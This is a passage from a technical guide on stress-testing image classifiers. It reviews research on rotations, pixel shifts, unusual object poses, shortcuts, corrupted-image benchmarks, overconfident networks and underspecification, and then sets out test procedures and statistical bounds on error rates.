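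Rotating or shifting an image pushes some of it out of the frame, which might explain the errors. To check, the researchers put a black border around each image so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on the bordered images. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Training against small pixel changes didn't help much on CIFAR-10, where worst-case accuracy on the grid was 6.0%, and on MNIST it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. A developer therefore can't use robust accuracy at 8/255 to predict how accurate a classifier will be on tilted images.

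### Why gradient search misses the failures

Gradient search works well on pixel changes but did no better on rotations and shifts than a single random try. When an attacker can change 3,072 colour values separately, some combination nearly always raises the loss further. With a rotation and a shift, the attacker can change only three numbers, and the loss rises and falls repeatedly as each one changes. The search stops at the nearest small peak, although a much higher one may lie a few degrees away. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for several images and found many of these low peaks. On MNIST they found fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction to follow.

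The angles at which a classifier misclassifies a single image are also scattered. It might label a photograph correctly when rotated by 4 degrees, wrongly at 6, correctly at 8 and 10, and wrongly at 12. Correct labels at −30, 0 and 30 degrees are therefore weak evidence that the classifier will be right at the angles in between.

Random tries are a cheap alternative to the grid, and their power is easy to calculate. If the classifier fails on a share p of the versions of an image, the chance that k random tries include at least one failure is

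1 − (1 − p)^k

If a classifier gets an image wrong in 20% of its versions, ten random tries have an 89% chance of finding an error. If it gets only 1% of the versions wrong, that chance is about 10%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 tries. Most images in the study failed at only a small share of the grid points, although a substantial minority failed at a fifth or more. This is why ten tries found so many errors and the full grid found more. It also means that an attacker who can submit a few tilted copies needs neither the model's weights nor special skill.

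### Training on bad angles, and voting

The usual remedy is to rotate and shift the training images at random. On CIFAR-10, this raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%. On ImageNet, worst-case accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.0% to 66.0%.

Engstrom and colleagues did better with worst-of-10 training. Each time an image comes up in training, the program makes ten random versions of it and trains on the one with the highest loss. Training takes about six times as long. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet rose to 52.8%, and clean accuracy stayed at 76.1%.

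They also tried voting, in which the program makes several copies of the incoming image, with random rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5%, and outputs the label that most copies receive. Together with worst-of-10 training, voting raised worst-case accuracy to 56.5% on ImageNet and, with a slightly wider range of training rotations, to 81.5% on CIFAR-10. Voting only helps if the classifier labels most of the copies correctly. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, it raised worst-case accuracy only to 7.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%.

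These simple methods produced large gains, but the best ImageNet system had a clean accuracy of 74.9%, so more than 18% of the images still went from a right label to a wrong one somewhere on the grid. The gains also depend on details unrelated to the object, such as whether a program fills the empty corners left by a rotation with black or with a mirrored copy of the picture. A CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly rotated images with black corners had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% on test images with black corners, and 40.6% on test images with mirrored corners. A real camera produces neither, so a developer should fill the corners with real surroundings cut from a larger photograph.

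### One-pixel shifts and downsampling

Much smaller shifts can also change a label. This is surprising, because most image networks use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position. If an object moves one pixel to the right, the detector's responses should move with it.

The trouble comes from downsampling, in which networks repeatedly shrink their internal grids to save computation, often by keeping every second value. Suppose a row of responses is 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the network keeps the first, third and fifth values. It keeps 0, 0, 0 and loses the 9. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 and the network keeps 0, 9, 0. Under the sampling theorem of signal processing, samples must be closer together to preserve finer detail, and many standard designs space them too far apart. Azulay and Weiss drew attention to the resulting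 failures in 2018. Downsampling may also contribute to the scattered angles at which classifiers fail, since every rotation places a picture's details differently on the grid, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test this.

Six years later, Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether larger training sets or better designs had solved the problem. They cut a window of 224 by 224 pixels from each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Moving the window sideways by one pixel imitates a tiny turn of the camera, because one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. They used only photographs in which the object stayed fully inside every window.

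A random one-pixel shift changed the label for 2.4% of images with DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled images, and for 5.6% with open-CLIP, which learned from two billion captioned images. Choosing the worst one-pixel shift for each image raised these rates to 6.6% for DINOv2 and 14.6% for open-CLIP, and allowing shifts of up to nine pixels raised them to 15.8% and 34.8%. Some of these changes turn a wrong label into a right one, so these figures measure instability rather than error.

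The paper's headline figure, that a one-pixel shift affects about 40% of images, measures changes in image matching, not misclassification. The researchers used each network's internal description of a picture to find the most similar photograph in a set of 1,300. For about 40% of the test images, some one-pixel shift changed which photograph they found. This matters for image search and for programs built on these descriptions.

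Engineers have designed networks that are provably immune to cyclic shifts, in which a column of pixels that leaves one side of the image reappears on the other, but cameras don't produce such shifts. One of these networks still changed its label for 2.7% of images under the worst realistic one-pixel shift, a smaller share than for DINOv2.

Shifman and Weiss proposed a remedy that needs no retraining. The program scores every possible smaller window of the image with a fixed formula and classifies only the window with the highest score. Two photographs that differ by one pixel share nearly all their possible windows, so the same window usually wins in both. For an image n pixels wide, a window k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that some shift changes the winner is at most

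1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

if the winning window is equally likely to lie anywhere. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 9%. In the experiment the label changed even less often, because DINOv2 often gave two different windows the same label. The worst one-pixel shift changed the label for about 1.3% of images instead of 6.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to about 82.5%.

### Turning the object instead of the picture

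In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to test the effect of turning an object such as a bus, which brings other sides into view, unlike rotating a photograph of it. They bought about a hundred detailed 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, mostly vehicles and street objects. The Inception-v3 classifier correctly labelled 83.2% of ordinary views of these objects, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs.

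The researchers then chose poses at random, drawing each of the three rotation angles uniformly from the full circle and also varying the object's distance and its place in the frame. They tested three million images of each object. For the median object, the classifier labelled 3.09% of the images correctly, and the figure ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella.

They also looked for the smallest turn that causes an error. Starting from poses the classifier had labelled correctly, they changed one angle at a time to 100 random values. The smallest turn that produced a wrong label was typically 8.0 degrees for tipping forwards or backwards, 9.2 degrees for rolling sideways, and 10.3 degrees for turning about the vertical axis. A hundred random values are on average 3.6 degrees apart, so a finer search might have found smaller turns. The starting poses, however, came from the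 random sample, and many were probably already close to failure. When other researchers turned different objects 10 degrees from upright, later networks labelled between 91% and 100% of images correctly. A developer should therefore not conclude that a ten-degree turn is enough to make a classifier fail on ordinary views.

The 97% figure comes from uniform sampling, which gives an upside-down bus the same weight as an upright one and includes objects so far away that they fill little of the picture. The error rate on a real road depends instead on how often each pose occurs there. The classifier was wrong on about 17% of ordinary views and, averaged over the 30 objects, on about 93% of random poses. If one object in a hundred appeared in a random pose and the rest in ordinary views, the overall error rate would be about 18%. If one in ten did, it would be about 24%. The experiment supports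 the forecast that an error is very likely once a vehicle has overturned.

Errors found on one network nearly always occurred on others. AlexNet, an older network, mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence. But it also mislabelled 99.7% of random poses of the same objects, which weakens the evidence that the two networks share faults.

As a stronger check, the researchers collected 150 real photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and recreated the poses with their 3D models. The classifier also mislabelled 98.3% of the recreations based on photographs with unusual views, so artificial graphics can't account for most of the failures.

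### Photographers' habits and missing 3D structure

People took the photographs in ImageNet, and people mostly photograph a bus upright, from the front or side. Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same kind of object for the closest matches to a selection of failing poses, but none looked similar. This suggests that the classifier fails on poses it rarely saw in training. Results for balls, which look much the same from every side, partly fit this explanation. The classifier was wrong on only 4% to 5% of random poses of three footballs. It was wrong on nearly half for a volleyball and a table-tennis ball, though often with an understandable label such as "golf ball".

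Adding the missing views to the training data helped mainly with the objects used in training. The researchers retrained AlexNet with about 1,300 failing images of each of the 30 objects. The median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects of the same kinds, such as a different school bus, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The researchers suspected that the network may also have used the plain grey background as a clue. A developer who retrains on failures and then tests on the same objects would therefore overestimate how well the classifier handles new ones.

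The gain on new objects may also have been small because the classifier lacked information about 3D structure. A program can compute how a photograph of a bus would look if the camera were tilted, because that only rearranges the pixels, but it can't compute the underside of the bus from a photograph of the front. People seem to recognize unfamiliar views by knowing how solid objects look from different sides, whereas a standard classifier has to learn each view from examples. Alcorn and colleagues suggested building 3D information into classifiers but did not test the idea.

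### Larger networks and comparison with people

By 2023 larger networks had narrowed the gap. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on 27,540 rendered images of 17 objects. They turned each object about one axis at a time and compared accuracy with that on images within 10 degrees of upright. Accuracy fell by 29.5 percentage points on average. The drop was 45.5 points for the weakest network and 14.5 for the best, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, whose training used 300 million images and included rotated copies.

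Training data alone did not explain the difference. A smaller network trained by the same method on the same 300 million images did no better than many networks trained on far fewer, and networks trained on 3.6 billion images without rotated copies did not beat the best network. Training on rotated pictures made networks robust to rotations of the whole picture but not to rotations of the object itself. Errors were most common at 90 degrees, so a test that includes only small tilts and upside-down objects would miss the worst angles.

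Abbas and Deny found that, for most networks, accuracy on objects that were both turned and resized was close to the product of the accuracies on each change alone. For example, a classifier that is right on 90% of turned objects and 80% of resized ones would be right on about 72% (0.9 × 0.8) of objects with both changes. When they combined turns about all three axes with changes of size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points. Developers can use this product rule to roughly predict accuracy on combinations they have not tested, though Abbas and Deny checked it only for turning and resizing.

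They also tested the networks on about 10,000 frames from videos people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects, and four networks did about equally well on both. People walking around a chair seldom film it from below, so for a product whose users point a phone at things, the 5.2-point drop is probably closer to what they would experience than the 29.5-point drop. The larger figure is more relevant for a robot that picks through a heap of fallen objects.

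Some failures may be unavoidable, because a jeep seen from directly below could be almost any car. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) therefore gave people and networks the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. Each image came with two labels, one right and one wrong, so guessing would score 50%. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. Five networks that process only images averaged 67.1%, and the best, SWAG, reached 70.1%. All five had been nearly perfect on upright objects.

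The choice of images exaggerates the gap. The researchers picked them using another network, EfficientNet, which had mislabelled 45 of the 96 rotated images. They also took the wrong label in each pair from EfficientNet's guesses. Networks tend to make the same mistakes, so these choices made the test harder for networks than for people. On the 51 rotated images that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, SWAG reached 82%, while people were still nearly perfect. The gap is therefore real, but SWAG's score of 70.1% doesn't estimate its accuracy on randomly rotated objects.

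When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to 69.8%, about the same as the networks', but they made different mistakes from the networks. Networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while people usually recognised its overall shape. A person would therefore be a better check on a network than a second network would.

The accuracy of vision-language models varied widely on the same images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was right on 97.7% of the rotated objects, close to the human score, while GPT-4o scored 84.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%. Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why Gemini did so well. It may have trained on more rotated objects, or even on these same objects, since the 3D models were available online. Still, its score shows that neural networks are not inherently brittle to pose.

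### Vision-language models in 2026

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested how changes to an image affect a model's answers to questions about it. It used 42 changes at three strengths each and 7 that are either on or off, for 133 settings in total. The main results are averages over nine models with downloadable weights. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture, turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 changes did at their highest strength. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, while the weakest setting of a glass-like blur lowered it by 8.1, although the darkening looks far worse to a person.

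Resampling and elastic distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. Resampling changes an image's resolution by computing new pixel values from the old ones, and software often does this without anyone noticing. The researchers suspect that resampling disturbs the small square patches into which most of these models divide a picture. If a developer tests a model on original files but deploys it behind a program that rescales them, the test results may not hold in deployment.

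Part of the 10.3-point loss on upside-down pictures may come from the test itself. The researchers kept the questions and answers the same after every change, but a flip can alter the right answer to a question about what is above or to the left of something. MMBench also covers much more than naming objects, so the loss is not a drop in classification accuracy.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two different tasks, naming a rotated object and reasoning about its rotation. In the reasoning task, a model received two images and had to say whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half the pairs were true rotations, by 10 to 90 degrees for letters. With printed English letters, GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the true rotations and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 79%. With handwritten English letters, they recognised 39% and 37%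 respectively. Both models seldom accepted a false pair in either test, so their main error was answering "no" too often. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's recognition of rotated Malayalam letters from 34% to 85%, which suggests that some of the failure comes from how the model approaches the question.

The same two models found it much easier to name the object. They picked the right name from seven options, such as "dog" and "guitar", for 94.5% to 100% of pairs, depending on whether the images were photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches. But many of these pairs also contained the unrotated picture, and a model could have named the object from that one, so the result doesn't establish that either model would recognise the rotated picture alone.

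*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including the newer GPT-5.4, on photographs of real products on a turntable. GPT-5.4 could tell whether a product had turned between two photographs in 97.9% of cases. It correctly classified the turn as small, medium or large 53.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. When the researchers asked three smaller models for the exact angle, at least 91.8% of the answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, even though most of the true angles were none of these. A linear classifier that read the models' internal values estimated the rough size of the turn better than the models' own answers did, so the models had some information about the turn that they failed to use.

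Poor reasoning about angles is not in itself a fault for someone who only needs correct labels, but it matters if the developer plans to have the model judge whether an object is turned too far for its label to be trusted. A separate program that measures the angle would be safer. None of these three studies measured how often a leading commercial model misnames a single rotated object, and the 2024 scores of the Gemini and Claude models differed too much for a developer to assume that a new model will be good at it.

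### A test procedure

A developer can combine these findings into a test. Take the maker of the shoe classifier, whose camera looks down on a conveyor belt.

1. List the changes that the operating conditions allow, with a range for each. Shoes can land at any angle, so the range for rotation is the full circle. They can lie off-centre, on their sides or upside down, and they come in different sizes. Mirror images belong on the list only if the camera or its software could produce them, and resampling belongs there if any program rescales the pictures.

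2. Produce the changed images as the real system would. Cut shifted and rotated views from a larger photograph, so that real surroundings fill the edges, and run them through the same software as in use. For shoes on their sides, take new photographs on a turntable or render 3D models. Set some shoes aside for testing only, and never retrain on them.

3. Where two or three numbers describe the change, try a full grid. Steps of 2 degrees around the circle, each with the unshifted image and its eight one-pixel shifts, give 180 × 9 = 1,620 versions of an image, or 1.62 million runs for a thousand images. Add larger shifts to cover the rest of the range. Then halve the steps and repeat until worst-case accuracy stops falling. The ImageNet grid of Engstrom and colleagues moved in steps of 12 pixels, and one-pixel shifts can change labels, so even their 31.4% is probably higher than the true worst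 case.

4. Where the grid would be too large, sample at random and then search near the worst results. At 10-degree steps, three rotation angles already give 46,656 orientations of one shoe, before any change of distance or position. A gradient search can be useful at this stage if it starts from a good place. When Alcorn and colleagues started from the best of 300 random poses, it produced a chosen wrong label in 92% of attempts, against 78% for further random sampling.

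5. Test changes together as well as separately, and compare the results with the product rule. A result far below the product points to an interaction that separate tests would miss.

6. Ask people to label a sample of the failing images without time pressure. If they can't name the object either, the remedy is a second camera or a refusal to answer, since more training can't supply what the picture doesn't show.

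The results should include clean accuracy, average accuracy over the poses expected in use, and worst-case accuracy over everything tried. Accuracy should also be broken down by label and range of angles, because it can collapse at 90 degrees without much effect on the average over the full circle. The share of images whose predicted label changes after a one-pixel shift is also worth reporting, because it is easy to compute and measures instability without correct labels. Readers also need to know the ranges, the step sizes, the number of random tries, the method of filling the edges, and how the developer chose the objects.

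Testing might show that the shoe classifier is correct on 97% of unaltered images, is correct 93% of the time on average over the angles recorded on the belt, and classifies 70% of images correctly in all 1,620 versions, with most errors on boots at angles between 80 and 100 degrees. The maker could then photograph more boots at those angles, or fit a guide rail that stops them from lying across the belt.

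## Testing with unfamiliar inputs and changed conditions

In use, an unusual viewing angle often comes with other changes. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, listed by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), reports Major General Daniel Simpson's remarks on an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well under perfect conditions, when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then received data from another sensor viewing several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right about the new data "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

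If the second figure means an average confidence of 0.9, someone who trusted it would have expected about 10 errors in 100 decisions but got 75. Both figures are a general's spoken estimates, and the report doesn't give the number of images. Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the trial can't show which change caused the errors.

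A classifier may have to identify familiar objects under new conditions. One that reads speed-limit signs for a car, for example, may be given a sign in snow or a sign photographed by a new model of camera. Context can also mislead it. If nearly all the motorway signs in the training data showed 100 or more, the classifier may misread a 30 sign at motorway roadworks, even in perfect light. It will also receive images of things that belong to no trained class, such as a round advertisement with a number on it. Developers need separate tests for these cases because only the advertisement has no correct label.

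### Why a network can be confident about nonsense

A softmax classifier's confidences always add up to 1, so it must output a label for any picture, but it need not be confident. With ten labels, it could give each 0.1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this common type of network instead gives one label high confidence on inputs far from its training data.

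Their proof covers networks whose non-linear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers alone. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Now take an input and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The input crosses a few regions and then stays in one of them for good. From there each score changes at a constant rate, so the score with the highest rate pulls ahead without limit. If there are two labels and the lead is 0.5α, the confidence is

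1 / (1 + exp(−0.5α))

which is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 4 and 0.993 at α = 10. The argument fails only if the leading scores rise at exactly the same rate, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because colour values stop at 255, but the method behind it still works on them. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of 8.1. They then cut the values back to the permitted range, and the network was still more than 95% confident in 99.9% of cases. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that a suitably designed extra label prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, but unfamiliar photographs may not be far away in this sense.

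Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on ordinary pictures from other collections. They compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with one that they had trained to be unsure about noise:

| Input | Standard network | Trained to be unsure about noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.76 | 0.76 |
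| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The standard network was somewhat less confident about unfamiliar pictures, but the difference was too small to be much use as a warning. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. The special training eliminated overconfidence on noise but did not reduce it on CIFAR-100 images or pictures of classrooms, so a developer who tested only with noise would have thought the problem was solved.

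In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images with an algorithm that made random changes and kept those that raised a network's confidence in some label. For an MNIST network, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, though people could see no digit in them. An ImageNet network was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed each pixel separately, the images looked like television static, and the network's median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 rounds, although it was at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 labels. When the algorithm built images from regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds.

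The patterned images suggest that part of an object may be enough to produce a label, because a network only has to learn features that separate that label from the others. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to an MNIST network's training data under a separate label, but the algorithm found new ones for each retrained network. People are unlikely to come across such images by chance, so these results show that this kind of error exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

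### Shortcuts and misleading context

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. As an example, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images that followed this pattern. When they broke the pattern, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position instead of appearance.

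The network could have passed the original test by judging shape, judging position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No number of further test images of the same sort could have shown which rule it used. The network's design also matters, because a convolutional network could not have used position in this way.

Shortcuts in real data are harder to spot. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Testing it on more scans from the same hospitals would probably not have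 revealed the problem, because those scans would have contained the same tokens.

The direct test for a shortcut is to change the context without changing the object, and then to change the object in the same context. If a classifier labels a cow correctly on grass but wrongly on sand, or still outputs "cow" after the cow is removed from the image, it is relying on the grass. This test works only for contexts that somebody has thought to change, and testers might not have thought to cover up the metal token.

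### ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

Researchers published three widely used tests of changed conditions in 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated snow, to ImageNet's standard test images at five strengths. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet from new photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 object classes with ImageNet. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by collecting new images, following ImageNet's original method as closely as they could.

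ImageNetV2 was made by repeating ImageNet's collection process, with no intended change in conditions. In theory this should have made no difference, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C*, but classifiers were less accurate on the new dataset.

The other two tests caused much larger losses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, ran them on ResNet-50, a standard network, and on BiT, a larger one that had first trained on a much bigger collection. The corruptions are at full strength:

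| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |

The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet overstates the effect of the new settings, because the ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 labels and the 113 that ObjectNet shares seem to be harder than average. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed about 24.5% of ordinary photographs with those 113 labels, compared with 16.0% of ImageNet photographs in general.

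### How newer models do

Newer models handle such inputs better, but most still lose accuracy. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, asked vision-language models to classify images by choosing from the list of ImageNet labels. GPT-4o correctly classified 77.2% of ordinary images, 71.6% of ImageNetV2 and 62.5% of ImageNet-C. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 62.9% on ordinary images to 54.5% on ImageNetV2 and 40.8% on ImageNet-C. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored one point higher on ImageNetV2 than on the original images, but 19 points lower on ImageNet-C. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to their successors.

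A good score on ImageNet-C has also become hard to interpret. In 2019 a typical network had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, so blur and noise were new to it. Many current networks have trained on huge collections of images from the internet, and Li, Klein and colleagues easily found blurred, noisy and snowy pictures in one of these, LAION. A network may do well on ImageNet-C because it copes with unfamiliar conditions or because it trained on similar images.

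They therefore invented six distortions that should be rare even on the internet. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another scatters small patches of them over it, and a third covers it with geometric shapes. They reduced the labels to 16 so that networks could be compared with people. The best network averaged 67.5% accuracy and GPT-4o scored 54.1%. The 19 people tested, who had 2.5 seconds to view each image, averaged 47.0%, and the best of them scored 55.2%. A few years earlier, people had comfortably beaten networks on tests of this kind.

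At full strength, the scattered patches hid about 92% of the object, and the researchers think that some networks outperformed people by getting the label from what remained of the background. Relying on the background would reduce accuracy wherever it is misleading. On the mosaics, the best person scored 58.0% and the best network 53.6%, but the average person scored only 50.8%. The averages do not predict accuracy in use, because the researchers chose the strengths so that the hardest level would reduce either people or a reference network to guessing.

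Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on distorted ones. Two networks of similar size scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet, but 36.4% and 47.1% on the distorted images. Averages also hid large differences between distortions. One version of a network called BEiT averaged 47.7%, but scored 70.2% on images whose brightness varied in a checkerboard pattern and 11.8% on images covered in geometric shapes, where guessing would score about 6%.

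More realistic changes can still lower accuracy. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models the same questions about the same scenes before and after editing the images to add physical difficulties such as glare, shadow or clutter. Accuracy for the Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. The questions went beyond naming objects, so these figures don't measure classification accuracy. The InternVL3.5 models lost only 0.1 percentage points, but they had started at 10.0%. A small drop can mean that a model had little accuracy to lose, so a developer should report accuracy before and after the change as well as the difference.

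A change in what images show can affect a classifier's performance more than a change in the weather. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tested DINOv3, a general-purpose image network and the successor to DINOv2, on medical images. The network did well on chest X-rays but significantly worse than specialised networks on pathology slides. Someone who had seen only the X-ray results could easily have overestimated how well it would do on the slides.

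### Equal test scores, different failures

D'Amour and colleagues found that a network's weaknesses follow only partly from its training data and design. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. Developers can't tell from such a test which of these networks will cope best with new conditions, so they get one more or less by chance.

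To measure the effect, the researchers trained ResNet-50 fifty times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices in training such as the starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images hardly varied, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 95% of such networks would score between 15% and 25%. Two of the fifty networks, picked at random, gave different labels to half of the ObjectNet photographs.

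Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do better on corrupted images, and accuracy under one kind of corruption did not reliably predict accuracy under another. Scale did not remove the problem. Across thirty BiT networks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with changed contrast.

The same thing happened with ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting weights. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the classifiers matched confidence to accuracy almost equally well on all four familiar cameras, but differed considerably from each other on the new one. The test included only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers calculated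 that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference.

The results of a stress test apply only to the set of weights that was tested. If the maker of a traffic-sign classifier retrains it, even on the same images with the same settings, its results in snow and fog may change while its ordinary test score stays the same. The maker therefore has to repeat the stress tests on the version that will go into the car.

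### Choosing conditions to test

Public tests such as ImageNet-C are a convenient start, but a sign reader will never have to classify most of their images. D'Amour and colleagues, quoted in Datanami (2020), recommend designing tests around the details of the deployment instead of standardising on particular benchmarks.

1. List the ways in which use will differ from the training data. One method is to follow the image from the road to the label: the sign itself (faded, bent, a new design), its surroundings, the light and weather, the camera, the software that compresses or resizes the picture, and the country and year. Wu and colleagues offer a ready-made list of 16 difficulties under the headings of material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, including mirror-like surfaces, local glare and objects partly out of the frame. Their list is for robots, and it leaves out snow and changes of camera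 model.

2. Look for differences that nobody has noticed. If some images from real use are available, Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell two collections apart. If it can distinguish the training images from those in use, the conditions have changed in some way, even if people can't see how.

3. Collect real cases where possible, and edit or render the rest. Wu and colleagues did both, and also picked naturally difficult pictures out of existing collections. Editing may leave traces of its own, so the maker should compare some edited pictures of snow with real ones. Mild versions belong in the test as well, since Saxena and colleagues found that how bad a change looks is a poor guide to how much it hurts.

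4. Test the context with matched pictures. Put the same sign beside a motorway and a village street, and include both roads with the sign removed.

5. Add things that have no right label, especially ones that resemble a speed-limit sign, such as weight limits, house numbers and round advertisements. Accuracy has no meaning here, so count how often the classifier's confidence is high enough for the car to act on the label.

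6. Report each group separately. Suppose that 2% of the test images show rain at night, and the classifier is right on 40% of those and 98% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 96.8%, which gives no hint of the problem.

The choice of cases also depends on what the developer wants to learn. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test should have a clear change of conditions, a well-defined right answer, and cases that most current models find hard. Hard cases help developers discover kinds of failure efficiently, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often those failures will occur.

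### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

Failing to find a gap in a list of test conditions doesn't show that the list is complete, because there is no master list of everything a camera might see. D'Amour and colleagues call good coverage of potential failures "a major challenge" in a remark quoted in Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*.

Even a list of every condition would not cover every combination. If each of the 16 difficulties in RoboStressBench can be present or absent, there are 65,536 combinations, without counting differences in strength. Roads also change, and an authority may introduce a new typeface for its signs after testing ends.

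The fifty ResNet-50 networks are evidence against assuming that a classifier which passes enough varied tests will pass the next one, since doing well under one corruption did not reliably go with doing well under another. Passing tests on snow, fog and glare is good evidence of how a classifier will perform in similar conditions, but the maker should record its accuracy as unknown for any condition that wasn't tested, such as a lens scratched by a car wash.

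## Estimating how often the classifier will fail in use

Suppose the maker of a sign reader tests it on 3,000 road photographs and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, since a classifier that fails on one photograph in 5,000 would pass this test more than half the time. But the maker can calculate which error rates would make this result unlikely.

If the classifier is wrong on a share p of photographs and the tests are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n tests is

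(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 error-free tests, the bound is 0.1%. Supporting the claim "below one in a million" takes about 3 million.

Each error found in testing raises the upper bound on the error rate. With one error in n tests, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the maker would need about 4,700 tests to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. With 5 errors in 1,000 tests, the observed rate is 0.5% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, so the upper end is about seven times the lower.

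### How far a car must drive

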